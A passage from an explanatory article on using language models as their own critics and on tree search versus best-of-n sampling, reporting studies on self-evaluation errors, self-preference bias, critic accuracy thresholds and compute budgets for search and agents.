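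One likely reason is that the error rates came from answers made for the test, while the critic in the loop had to check wrong answers that GPT-4 had just proposed as solutions. GPT-4 is more likely to accept an expression it has already miscalculated as 24 than an arbitrary wrong one. Another likely reason is that each false criticism went back to the actor, which could then abandon a good approach. On expressions that really equalled 24, the critic calculated 24 in 81.6% of cases but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still rejected the answer.

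Yao and colleagues' tree search solved 74% of these puzzles, also with GPT-4 in both roles. Their critic judged the numbers left after each equation, and the search kept the best five states, so one wrong verdict rarely decided the outcome. The actor also never saw the critic's comments. The two teams used different prompts, so several things could account for the gap. Still, the results show that self-evaluation can fail in one design and work in another with the same model and problems.

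#### Guessing again instead of listening to feedback

In three of the four domains, giving GPT-4 more detail about its mistakes made little difference. It eventually solved 38% of the graph colouring problems when told only that its colouring was wrong, 37% when told the first error, and 34% when told every error. Blocksworld was the exception, where GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when the checker named the first faulty action.

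Separate guesses, made with no memory of earlier attempts, did about as well as rich feedback in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, but needed 25 tries to match it in Game of 24. Each guess also takes much less compute, because its prompt contains no earlier attempts. In a feedback loop, the prompt for round 15 contains 14 earlier attempts, so the model processes 105 old attempts over the 15 rounds.

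Taking the most common of 15 answers barely helped (6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four tasks). Most of the gain therefore came from having many candidates and a reliable way to identify a correct one, which GPT-4 could not provide itself.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) similarly reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 became less accurate on school word problems and common-sense questions when they reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. Some reviews changed right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy fell less for stronger models.

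### What changed with reasoning models

Developers train today's reasoning models to check and revise as they write, so results from GPT-4 may not apply to them. In 2025, Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each critic judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. They measured the verifier gain, which is how much more often the accepted answers are right than the actor's answers overall.

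For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families in the study, the gain was negligible when a model judged its own answers, limited when it judged answers from another model in its family, and largest when it judged answers from a different family. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from judging themselves. Across the models, better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

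This training improved the Qwen3 models' own accuracy by 35.4% on average and the Qwen2.5 models' by 8.2%. Afterward, both groups accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-evaluation, although they rejected fewer right answers. They also became clearly better at judging answers from other model families.

#### Why a better model gains less from judging itself

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do the critic's work before they answer. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Qwen3 used them in 96% of its outputs and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases can't distinguish real checks from habitual wording, so 96% is an upper estimate of how often Qwen3 usefully checks itself, but the difference between the two groups of models is still very large.

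A small example shows how this can make a critic look worse. Suppose an older model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 30 are careless slips that it would notice on a second reading. The other 20 come from misunderstanding the subject, and it would approve them however often it reread them. If it judges its own answers and accepts all the right ones, it accepts 70, of which 50 are right, so the accuracy of its accepted answers is 71%, a gain of 21 points.

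Suppose that training teaches the model to catch those slips while it writes. It gets 80 questions right, and its 20 errors are all misunderstandings. As its own critic, it accepts every answer, so the gain is zero and its false positive rate rises from 40% to 100%. Yet its ability to spot errors hasn't changed, and 80% without a separate critic is better than the old model's 71% with one.

A higher false positive rate after training therefore doesn't prove that training made the model more biased towards its own work. But the cross-family results show that many of the remaining errors are detectable, since critics from other model families caught more of them. Either way, a developer will probably gain little from a second pass by the same reasoning model if it only accepts or rejects.

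Asking a model to compare its own solutions can work better than taking its most common answer. It did in the GenSelect tests for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer as Qwen3. Lu and colleagues also tested only models smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

### The same mistake twice

The simplest reason self-evaluation fails is that the critic has the same misconception as the actor. On the shirt problem, an actor that believes adding 20% undoes a 20% discount answers $96. A critic that checks by solving the problem again will also get $96 and approve, but one that takes 20% off $96 will find the mistake. So a model can catch some of its own misconceptions if the check doesn't repeat the steps that went wrong.

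Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a model has the same blind spots when it judges answers as when it writes them. They took answers to 500 difficult user questions and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of fault, one at a time, to make 2,000 damaged answers. A fault might reverse a condition, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator. Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the damaged answers, once with a hint about the fault and once without.

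The judging test used cases where Qwen3-8B had repaired the fault with the hint but not without it, so the better answer in each pair was known. Flash picked the better answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the fault itself without a hint, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the hint.

Some faults are harder for everybody, so part of this gap would exist even if writing and judging were separate skills. The gap is still just as much of a problem for a search, because a developer most needs the critic on hard questions.

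When Qwen3-8B judged pairs of its own repairs, it picked the better one 67.6% of the time, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 80.8% of the time on the same pairs. On repairs by Gemini 3 Flash, Flash and Pro were about equally accurate, at 54.4% and 54.6%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures somewhat understate the judges' accuracy. Still, using a stronger model from the same company as the judge didn't help on the faults that Flash couldn't fix.

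Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were in meaning, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The more similar the actor's and critic's solutions were, the more wrong answers the critic accepted, whether or not the two models came from the same family. When they came from different families, the gain clearly shrank as similarity grew.

### A preference for its own text

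Models also tend to favour text that they wrote. The 2024 paper *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* had models score their own and other models' summaries from 1 to 5, then compared the scores. If GPT-4 gave a Claude 2 summary a 2 and its own summary of the same article a 3, the Claude 2 summary got a relative score of 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries.

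A model that picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased, because its answer may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, raise this possibility because self-preference often grows with a model's size and capability, and more capable models write better answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews the evidence and notes that a bias remains after researchers account for quality. It suggests that models may also prefer text because it is familiar, or because it is in a style they consider good and therefore use themselves.

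Quality probably doesn't fully explain why models prefer their own output. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* describes an experiment in which models preferred résumés they had generated to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality.

The effect of a critic's general preference for its own text depends on where the candidates come from. If the same model writes all of them, the preference gives no candidate an advantage over the others. It can still make the critic score candidates too high or accept too many when it judges them one at a time. In depth-first search, inflated scores keep branches that lead nowhere above the threshold, and the search wastes steps on them.

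When the pool includes plans from other models or from a person, the critic's preference for its own model's plans can decide the vote. This does the most harm when the developer added the outside plans because the first actor's were poor. If the critic actually prefers a style, the bias can matter even with a single actor, because the critic will favour the most typical plans over an unusual one that is right.

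### Agreement is not accuracy

A developer might look for a model whose judgments match its writing, because a critic that understands the task differently from the actor may reject sound work or accept work that breaks a requirement. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how well judgments and writing match in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

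In each test, a model had to produce something with a given property and then, in a separate call, judge whether it had that property. In one, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something with certain attributes, such as being clearly marked. When asked whether the example had all of those attributes, it answered no.

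The tests covered 491 concepts, and results varied a lot between models and between kinds of test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.89 for producing a valid example of a concept and then recognizing it, but 0.60 for producing and recognizing a list of true examples.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared agreement with accuracy in medicine, using a collection of model mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for medical exam scores. In their statistical model, a rise of 0.1 in agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

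With only ten models, this is weak evidence of a general rule. Most of the link also came from one test, in which a model had to write and then judge a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. Within any one model, agreement on a medical concept didn't predict how many mistakes the model made on that concept, so a developer can't use agreement to find a critic's weak topics.

The result undercuts the idea that the critic's approval is good evidence of correctness. A model that consistently applies a wrong rule will make the mistake and then approve it, scoring perfectly on agreement. A developer therefore can't tell whether the actor's work is good from the fact that the critic approves nearly all of it.

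### When self-critique works

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a model's judgment of another model's claim adds no new observation, so it is circular for a program to treat that judgment as evidence, and a better model won't help. This has some merit as an argument about justification, because the approval alone does not connect the claim to anything outside the model. But the approval may still be useful in practice, because working through a check can turn up an error, just as a student can catch a slip by redoing a sum without learning any new facts.

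*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that one model can work as both actor and critic. The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, in both roles. The model wrote a plan, checked it, and tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt, up to ten times. The final plan counted as correct only if a sound checker confirmed it, but the model never saw the checker's verdict.

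| Task | First plan | After self-critique | After feedback from a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Package deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Package deliveries, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Robot in rooms with locked doors | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Robot in rooms with locked doors, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

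Taking five votes on each plan instead of one raised the score on the first task to 89.3%, close to the sound checker's. GPT-4o went from 42.8% to 64.2% on that task and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. A smaller open model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, didn't improve on Blocksworld.

#### The prompt made the difference

Stechly and colleagues had seen GPT-4 rise only from 40% to 55% on Blocksworld. The two studies used different models and different prompts for writing plans, but the critic's instructions seem to explain much of the gap. Bohnet and colleagues gave the critic the rules of the task and told it to go through the plan one action at a time, looking up each action's conditions, checking that they held, and writing down the new state.

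Suppose block A is on block B, and the plan starts by picking up B. The rules require the hand to be empty and the block to have nothing on top of it. The critic writes that A is on B, finds that the second condition fails, and rejects the plan at the first action. A critic that reads the whole plan and judges whether it looks right could easily miss the error.

The researchers then removed these instructions one after another and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The first plans were right about 56% of the time.

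| Instructions to the critic | Solved after self-critique |
|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure and an order to check every action | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
| Also without the order to check every action | 57.5% |

The critic in the last row had to reason in words before giving its verdict, but the prompt didn't specify how, and nearly all of the benefit vanished. This fits the objection about formal complexity fairly well. An algorithm can easily check Blocksworld plans, and the model got the benefit only when the prompt made it follow that algorithm.

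The critic's main remaining error was to accept bad plans. It very rarely rejected a good one, unlike GPT-4 in graph colouring.

#### How far this goes

All these planning tasks come with a complete list of rules, which is why a sound checker exists for them. Self-critique would be more valuable for a task where the rules are known but nobody has written a program to apply them, such as scheduling meetings from emails. Bohnet and colleagues point out that ordinary reasoning tasks often don't state their rules. A proof in plain English doesn't either, so a critic has no list of conditions to look up for a step like "it follows that". The models Bohnet and colleagues used also came out before reasoning models were common. A current model may already simulate the plan before it answers, which would leave less for a critic to add.

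Training can also help. Qwen3-1.7B chose better among its own solutions after Toshniwal and colleagues trained it to select solutions. That training used problems with known answers, so it is harder to apply to research plans and other tasks where the right answer is uncertain.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a critic from another model family. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing one whose solutions differ from the actor's, and advise against using strong reasoning models as their own critics. The new critic also has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the actor is. Suppose an actor is right half the time and, as its own critic, accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Then 58% of the accepted answers are right. With a critic from another family that accepts 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the figure rises to 68%. With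 a weak critic that accepts 60% and 50%, it falls to 55%, which is worse than using the actor as its own critic.

A developer can find out which case applies by running both critics on a few hundred solutions with known answers. Even a strong outside critic will miss some errors, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

When a program can check the actor's output, it is nearly always a better critic than the model. It can run the code, evaluate the expression or simulate the plan, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote them. But it can only choose among the candidates the actor writes. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 14% of the problems with a sound checker and 25 guesses. The checker also has to test the right thing. If the same model writes both a pricing function and its tests, it may wrongly assume in both that adding 20% undoes a 20% discount.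 For an item discounted from $100 to $80, the tests will then check for an original price of $96, and the faulty function will pass.

In many tasks, a program can check part of a plan. For a travel plan, it can add up the costs and confirm that no two bookings overlap, but it can't check whether the trip would be enjoyable. Stechly and colleagues propose combining many such partial critics. The program can discard the plans that break a firm rule and leave the model to judge the rest, which takes fewer model calls and gives the model fewer chances to approve an impossible plan.

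Hiding who wrote a candidate helps against self-preference. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation (2025)* reports that judges became more accurate after researchers altered texts to disguise their authorship, although some alterations didn't help. Hiding authorship doesn't correct misconceptions that the actor and critic share.

Finally, a developer can ask the model to compare candidates instead of judging each one separately, which helped QwQ-32B choose among its own solutions in the GenSelect tests. The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that comparison works best when the answers differ in little besides the fault. The judge preferred the sound answer in 97% to 99% of the pairs that differed only in the planted fault. When a model had rewritten both answers, so that they also differed in wording and layout, the judge's accuracy on the hardest faults fell to about 55%.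 The researchers found that changes in style influenced its choices.

Some of that fall is due to the choice of harder faults, but it is still another reason to ask the actor for short candidates in a common format, so that the critic sees mainly the decisions on which they differ. If every candidate contains the same mistake, comparing them won't expose it, and the critic needs a different way of checking or a candidate from another source.

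## Choosing at every step compared with choosing once at the end

Besides picking a critic, a developer has to decide whether to consult it once, when the solutions are finished, or after every step.

### What a tree adds and what it risks

A tree search can drop a solution that starts badly after one step, whereas in best-of-n the actor finishes it before the critic evaluates it. The search can then use the saved calls to extend a better start. Some can also return to an earlier state when a branch turns out badly.

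The risk is that the critic prunes the only branch that leads to the answer. Let $q$ be the chance that the critic keeps the right branch at any one step, independently of the other steps. After $d$ steps, the right branch is still there with probability

$$P(\text{right branch survives}) = q^d$$

With $q$ = 0.9, the right branch survives three steps 73% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time. To keep it through ten steps 90% of the time, the critic would have to keep it 99% of the time at each step. In best-of-n, the critic chooses only once, so it has only one chance to discard the right candidate.

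The formula assumes that only one branch is right at each step, but many problems have several. The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 has four good first equations, so losing one does little harm. If every step offered two right branches and the critic independently kept each 90% of the time, it would lose both only 1% of the time, and about 90% of ten-step searches would end on a right path.

#### The same 15 steps, used two ways

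Suppose a problem takes three steps, all of which must be right, and the actor can write 15 steps in total. Best-of-5 writes five complete solutions, while a tree search with a breadth limit of 1 writes five candidates for each step. Given one right and one wrong candidate, the critic picks the right one 90% of the time. In a larger pool, it is nine times as likely to choose any given right candidate as any given wrong one.

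The last column covers the case where unfinished work is harder to judge, so the critic is right in only 75% of pairs at the first two steps.

| Chance that a step is right | Best-of-5 | Tree, critic equally good at every step | Tree, critic weaker on unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 47% | 29% |
| 60% | 54% | 73% | 56% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 80% |

The tree helps most when the actor is weak. If the actor gets each step right 40% of the time, only 6% of complete solutions are right, so a set of five usually contains no right one. Five candidates for a single step include a right one 92% of the time. If the actor gets each step right 80% of the time, about half of all complete solutions are right, so the tree adds little, and a critic that misjudges unfinished work makes the tree worse than best-of-5. The tree also needs three rounds of judging instead of one.

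#### Keeping more branches, or going back

With a wider breadth limit, the right branch can survive even when the critic doesn't rank it first. If keeping five states instead of one raises $q$ from 90% to 99%, the right branch survives three steps 97% of the time and ten steps 90% of the time. In Yao and colleagues' Game of 24 test, raising the limit from 1 to 5 increased the share of puzzles solved from 45% to 74%. If the three steps were equally hard, the search would be getting each step right 77% of the time with a limit of 1 and 90% with a limit of 5. The wider search makes up to five times as many calls from the second round on.

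Backtracking helps when the right candidate is the critic's second choice. Suppose that at each step the critic ranks the right candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time. A search that follows only the first choice stays on the right path for three steps 34% of the time and for ten steps 3% of the time. If it can go back and try the second choice, the figures rise to 73% and 35%. This requires detecting that the first choice has failed. That is easy in Game of 24, where the search can check whether the last number is 24, but harder in essay writing, where a weak plan still leads to a finished essay.

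In *Plan of Thoughts*, Liu (2024) lets the search choose at each point whether to continue the current branch, return to the previous state, or ask the actor for a new thought. With GPT-3.5 as the actor and GPT-4 Turbo as the critic, it solved 89.4% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 31% for Yao and colleagues' tree with a similar pair of models. Part of the gain probably came from allowing up to an hour per puzzle, and the models were also newer versions.

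### How accurate the critic has to be

In February 2024, Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how good a critic must be before a tree search beats best-of-n. The actor, an open model called CodeLlama-13B, turned questions in English into database queries and solved school word problems by writing short Python programs. The researchers compared three methods:

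- Best-of-5, in which the critic scores five complete programs.
- A tree search that adds one clause of a query or one line of Python at a time.
- A revision loop, in which the actor rewrites the best program so far for up to ten rounds.

They first simulated the critic so they could set its accuracy. A program compared each candidate with the known answer to get a true score $s$ between 0 and 1. At 80% accuracy, the critic returned $s$ with 80% probability and $1 - s$ otherwise.

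Best-of-5 improved steadily as the critic became more accurate. The tree search did worse than both other methods when the critic was 80% accurate or less, then improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. On the database questions, every method needed a critic of about 80% accuracy to beat the actor's single greedy answer.

#### Why small error rates hurt the tree so much

Models struggled to judge partial programs in early tests, so the tree search had the actor complete each partial program several times and gave each new step the score of its highest-scoring completion.

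This rule magnifies the critic's mistakes. Suppose a bad step leads only to wrong programs, and the critic gives a wrong program top marks 20% of the time. With five completions, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets top marks, which makes the bad step look perfect. If the critic makes this mistake 10% of the time, the chance is still 41%. Best-of-n has the same weakness with a large pool, but in the tree search it can affect every step.

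Even with a perfect critic, every step can score zero until the search finds a correct program, so the search has to choose among ties. On the harder set of database questions, the revision loop solved 25 questions that the tree search missed. In 12 of them, the tree search had picked the wrong partial program from several with the same score.

#### Real critics

The researchers then used language models as critics. They asked each model whether a program was correct and measured the probability that it would answer "Yes". Given one right and one wrong query, CodeLlama-13B rated the right one higher 58% of the time on Spider, the easier set of database questions, and 49% of the time on Bird, the harder one. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 76% on both sets and 94% on school maths, but it was too expensive for the full experiments.

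In half of 50 pairs of queries that CodeLlama had misjudged, it had preferred a query that would not run. So the researchers had a program reject any query that failed to run and showed the critic the first rows of output from the others. CodeLlama's accuracy on Bird rose from 49.4% to 79.6%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 64.3% to 89.2%.

The table shows the share of questions solved. The actor's single greedy answer solved 62.3% on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

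| Critic | Spider, best-of-5 | Spider, tree | Bird, best-of-5 | Bird, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 55.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B, sees results | 65.5% | 62.5% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5, sees results | 67.0% | 66.0% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| CodeLlama-13B trained to judge, sees results | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Simulated perfect critic | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

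Seeing the results helped every method but did not make the tree better than best-of-5. Only the perfect critic gave the tree a statistically significant lead, and only on Spider. On school maths, the tree with GPT-3.5 scored 51% on 100 problems and best-of-5 scored 47.6% on a larger set, a difference that is also within the noise.

Tree search was far slower. On Bird, it took 263 to 273 seconds per question with the critics that received results, while best-of-5 took 16 to 18. In the same time, best-of-n could have processed about 75 candidates instead of five.

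Chen, White and colleagues also examined the 28 Spider questions that best-of-5 solved and tree search missed when both used the trained critic. The critic scored a wrong program above a right one in 17 of them, and the search stopped before finding a right program in the other 11. More searching would help with those 11 but would also produce more wrong programs for the critic to overrate.

The 90% threshold applies to one actor and one kind of tree search. It would shift with a weaker or stronger actor, or with a search that keeps several states instead of committing to the highest-scoring one.

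### A larger critic is not always a more accurate one

*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, an October 2024 study from Munich, seems to point the other way. Chen, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the actor and the critic separately and found that the actor's size mattered much more. They used Game of 24 and logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The models were mostly from Meta's Llama 3 family, and "8B" means 8 billion parameters.

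| Actor | Critic | Game of 24 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none (chain of thought) | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| 8B | 8B | 1.3% | 20.5% |
| 8B | 70B | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| 70B | none (chain of thought) | 10.4% | 40.4% |
| 70B | 2B | 10.8% | not tested |
| 70B | 8B | 33.4% | 52.0% |
| 70B | 70B | 33.8% | 52.0% |

With the 8B critic, replacing the 8B actor with the 70B one raised the score on Game of 24 from 1.3% to 33.4%. Replacing the 8B critic with the 70B one then added less than half a percentage point. With the 8B actor, tree search did no better than asking for an answer directly, which solved 2.3% of the puzzles.

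The two studies agree once a critic's size is separated from its accuracy. The Munich researchers also ran the tree with simulated critics, and for every actor it succeeded more often as the critic became more accurate. On the logic puzzles, the tree beat chain of thought only when the simulated critic was very accurate. Accuracy therefore mattered in the Munich study too, but the 70B model was hardly more accurate than the 8B model at this kind of judging. The 2B critic was clearly worse, and using it eliminated the tree's advantage.

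The actor matters in Game of 24 because of the early steps. Even with the 70B actor, fewer than a quarter of the equations proposed in the first two rounds could still lead to 24. Chen, White and colleagues used the same actor throughout, so they could not have seen the actor's importance in their experiments.

The Munich researchers recommend a large actor with a small critic, which saves a lot of computation. Their evidence comes from two kinds of puzzle and models from 2024. In the later GenSelect work on competition maths, an untrained 8B critic chose far better than an untrained 1.7B one.

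### Guiding the search by the actor's own probabilities

A search can also do without the critic. Every thought that the actor writes comes with a probability, and Pendurkar and Sharon use it to decide which state to extend next. Their method adapts *Levin tree search*, an older algorithm from game playing and planning. If $g(s)$ is the number of thoughts on the path to state $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the product of their probabilities, the cost of the state is

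$$\text{cost}(s) = \frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

and the search always extends the cheapest state. Suppose the actor gives plan A a probability of 60% and plan B 40%. It then splits evenly between two ways of continuing A, but gives one way of continuing B 90%. Plan A costs 1/0.6 = 1.7 and plan B 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the search extends A first and B second. Each continuation of A costs 2/0.3 = 6.7, and the likely continuation of B costs 2/0.36 = 5.6, so the search looks there next. A depth-first search would have explored everything below A before trying B.

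#### The bound and the temperature

The method comes with a guarantee. Let $H'$ be the set of finished answers in the tree of sampled thoughts. The number of states $N$ that the search extends before it reaches one of them satisfies

$$N \le \min_{s \in H'} \frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

If the search samples at most $b_{\max}$ thoughts from each state, the number of thoughts is at most $b_{\max}$ times the bound on the number of states. If the easiest answer to reach is three thoughts deep and each thought on the way to it has a probability of 50%, the bound is 3/0.125 = 24 states, or 72 thoughts with three per state. If each of those thoughts has a probability of only 10%, the bound is 3,000 states.

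The guarantee covers the first finished answer, which may be wrong. It does not cover a correct answer whose first step the actor never sampled.

If the answer lies on the path of the actor's highest-scoring thoughts, a higher temperature in the ranking formula makes that path less likely and so raises the bound. Suppose the search faces the earlier choice between plans scoring 2, 1 and 0 at three steps in a row. If the top-scoring plan is right each time, the bound is about 7 states at a temperature of 0.7, 10 at 1 and 23 at 2. Pendurkar and Sharon prove a more general version of this result for actors that give each token on the right path at least the probability-weighted average score. If the right path contains unlikely thoughts, a higher temperature can lower the bound.

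#### Results on a fixed budget

The experiments compared the new method with depth-first search, which used a critic on two of the three tasks. The budget counted each thought once, or twice if a critic also judged it, and was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, the new method solved 70.4% of logical deduction problems and depth-first search solved 49.0%. On four-step block-stacking problems, the new method solved 28.6% and depth-first search 19.0%. The two tied at 47% on sorting five numbers. The new method did at least as well as depth-first search in every combination of task and model.

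With a tighter budget of 15 thoughts, depth-first search did slightly better on the four-step block problems, because committing to one path reaches an answer sooner. All the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

The result is surprising because Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that a chain's probability was a poor guide to whether it was right. The probabilities may still be good enough to decide what to try next when the alternative is a small model's evaluation of its own unfinished work, which requires an extra call each time.

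### Comparisons at equal budgets

Many reported gains from tree search come from comparing a large search with a small number of samples. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens each method generated. They trained the 2023 model Llama 2 7B on examples of each task, and trained a copy of it to score partial and complete solutions. Best-of-32 and the tree searches both used this scorer.

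| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game of 24 tokens | Game of 24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |
| Standard tree search, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| Standard tree search, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| Standard tree search, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| Improved tree search, small | 500–2,000 | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 71.6% |
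| Improved tree search, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4% |
| Improved tree search, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |

At a similar number of tokens, the tree beat best-of-32 by about 30 points on Game of 24. On GSM8K's school math problems, the small tree used fewer tokens than best-of-32 but led by less than three points. This fits the idea that a bad first equation can ruin an attempt at Game of 24. The researchers tested only one size of best-of-n, so the table doesn't show how much additional samples would have helped.

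The standard search got worse with its largest budget. It used most of that budget on a few steps that looked good early, then chose the step it had tried most often, even when it had barely tested a better one.

The improved search uses *sequential halving* to give the closest contenders among the candidate steps the most trials. With eight candidates and 24 trials, it tries each candidate once and drops the worse half. It then tries each of the remaining four twice, drops the worse two, and tries each of the last two four times. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing this rule cut accuracy by 4.7 points from 60.1%.

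#### When search is not worth its cost

The August 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues lists three situations in which tree search pays badly:

- The critic's scores have little to do with whether an answer is right, so the search pursues whatever the critic wrongly likes.
- The problem is short or easy, so a large budget adds almost nothing.
- Judging takes up most of the computation, so the search can't look very far.

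In these cases they prefer best-of-n or a small majority vote. They recommend search mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can reliably check the final answer and papers often report gains of 10% to 40% over a single greedy answer. They expect little benefit from search in open-ended writing. The creative-writing test in Tree of Thoughts is a partial exception, since readers preferred the passages produced by tree search, but that search was very shallow, choosing one plan and then one passage.

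One suggested rule of thumb is to use 20% to 30% of the computation for judging. In the original Game of 24 search, nearly all the calls went to the critic. Calls differ in length, but the critic almost certainly used far more than 30% of the computation.

Token counts alone can hide such an imbalance. The survey asks researchers to report the two roles separately and estimates the total as

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{actor}}T_{\text{actor}} + 2P_{\text{critic}}T_{\text{critic}} + C_{\text{check}}$$

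where $P$ is a model's number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of running any checking program. Suppose an actor with 8 billion parameters processes 10,000 tokens and a critic with 70 billion processes 3,000. The critic accounts for 23% of the tokens, which looks reasonable, but for 420 of the 580 trillion operations, or 72%.

### Agents that act in the world

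Going back is easy when the search is all text, because the program only has to send the model an earlier version. It can be harder with an *agent*, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and sees the results, because its actions can change things outside the conversation. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) points out that an agent's errors compound with each step and that a bad action can be hard to correct.

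#### Language Agent Tree Search

In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) had the agent carry out its candidate actions and fed the results back into the search. From a chosen state, the actor proposes five actions, the program executes each one, and the critic scores the resulting states. The search then continues to an end point, and the outcome is used to update the value of every state on the path. If the attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which is included in later prompts.

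To choose which state to extend, the search uses a standard formula:

$$\text{UCT}(s) = \bar{V}(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

Here $\bar{V}(s)$ is the average value of state $s$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, $N(p)$ is the number of visits to the state before it, and $w$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose branch A has averaged 0.8 over 20 visits and branch B has averaged 0.6 over 2. With $w$ = 1, A scores 0.8 + 0.39 = 1.19 and B scores 0.6 + 1.24 = 1.84, so the search tries B next. A low score delays a branch but doesn't permanently remove it, which reduces the pruning risk.

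With GPT-3.5, the search answered 63% of 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, compared with 32% for a single attempt and 42% for the best of 250 separate attempts. The search ran 50 rounds with five actions each and needed about 173,000 tokens for each question it solved. In a simulated online shop, it bought exactly the right product 38% of the time, compared with 28% for one attempt and 32% for the best of 30.

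The Wikipedia result overstates what a user could expect, because the search received feedback from the test environment on whether each proposed answer was right. In real use, nobody involved knows the answer, so this feedback isn't available.

Zhou and colleagues name a second limit, that the method assumes the agent can return to an earlier state. The program can reset the page in a simulated shop, but an agent that tries five actions in a real shop to see which is best may place five orders.

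#### Saving states and rating actions first

One solution in software tasks is to save a snapshot of all the files before each attempt and restore it afterwards. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this, so an agent can try one fix for a bug, restore the files and try another. Snapshots can't undo emails, payments or messages to other people.

The other solution is to have critics choose before the program executes an action. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, uses an agent design called *triframe*, described in its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Before every action, one call to the model gives strategic advice, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The program executes only the action with the highest rating. This is a vote at every step with a breadth limit of 1, and it never needs to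 undo anything. However, the critics have to judge each action without seeing its result, and Chen, White and colleagues found that results improved a critic most.

Small improvements at each step matter a lot over a long task. If an agent takes 50 actions, each with a 1% chance of being a mistake it can't undo, it has a 61% chance of finishing without one. If raters caught half of those mistakes, the chance would rise to 78%.

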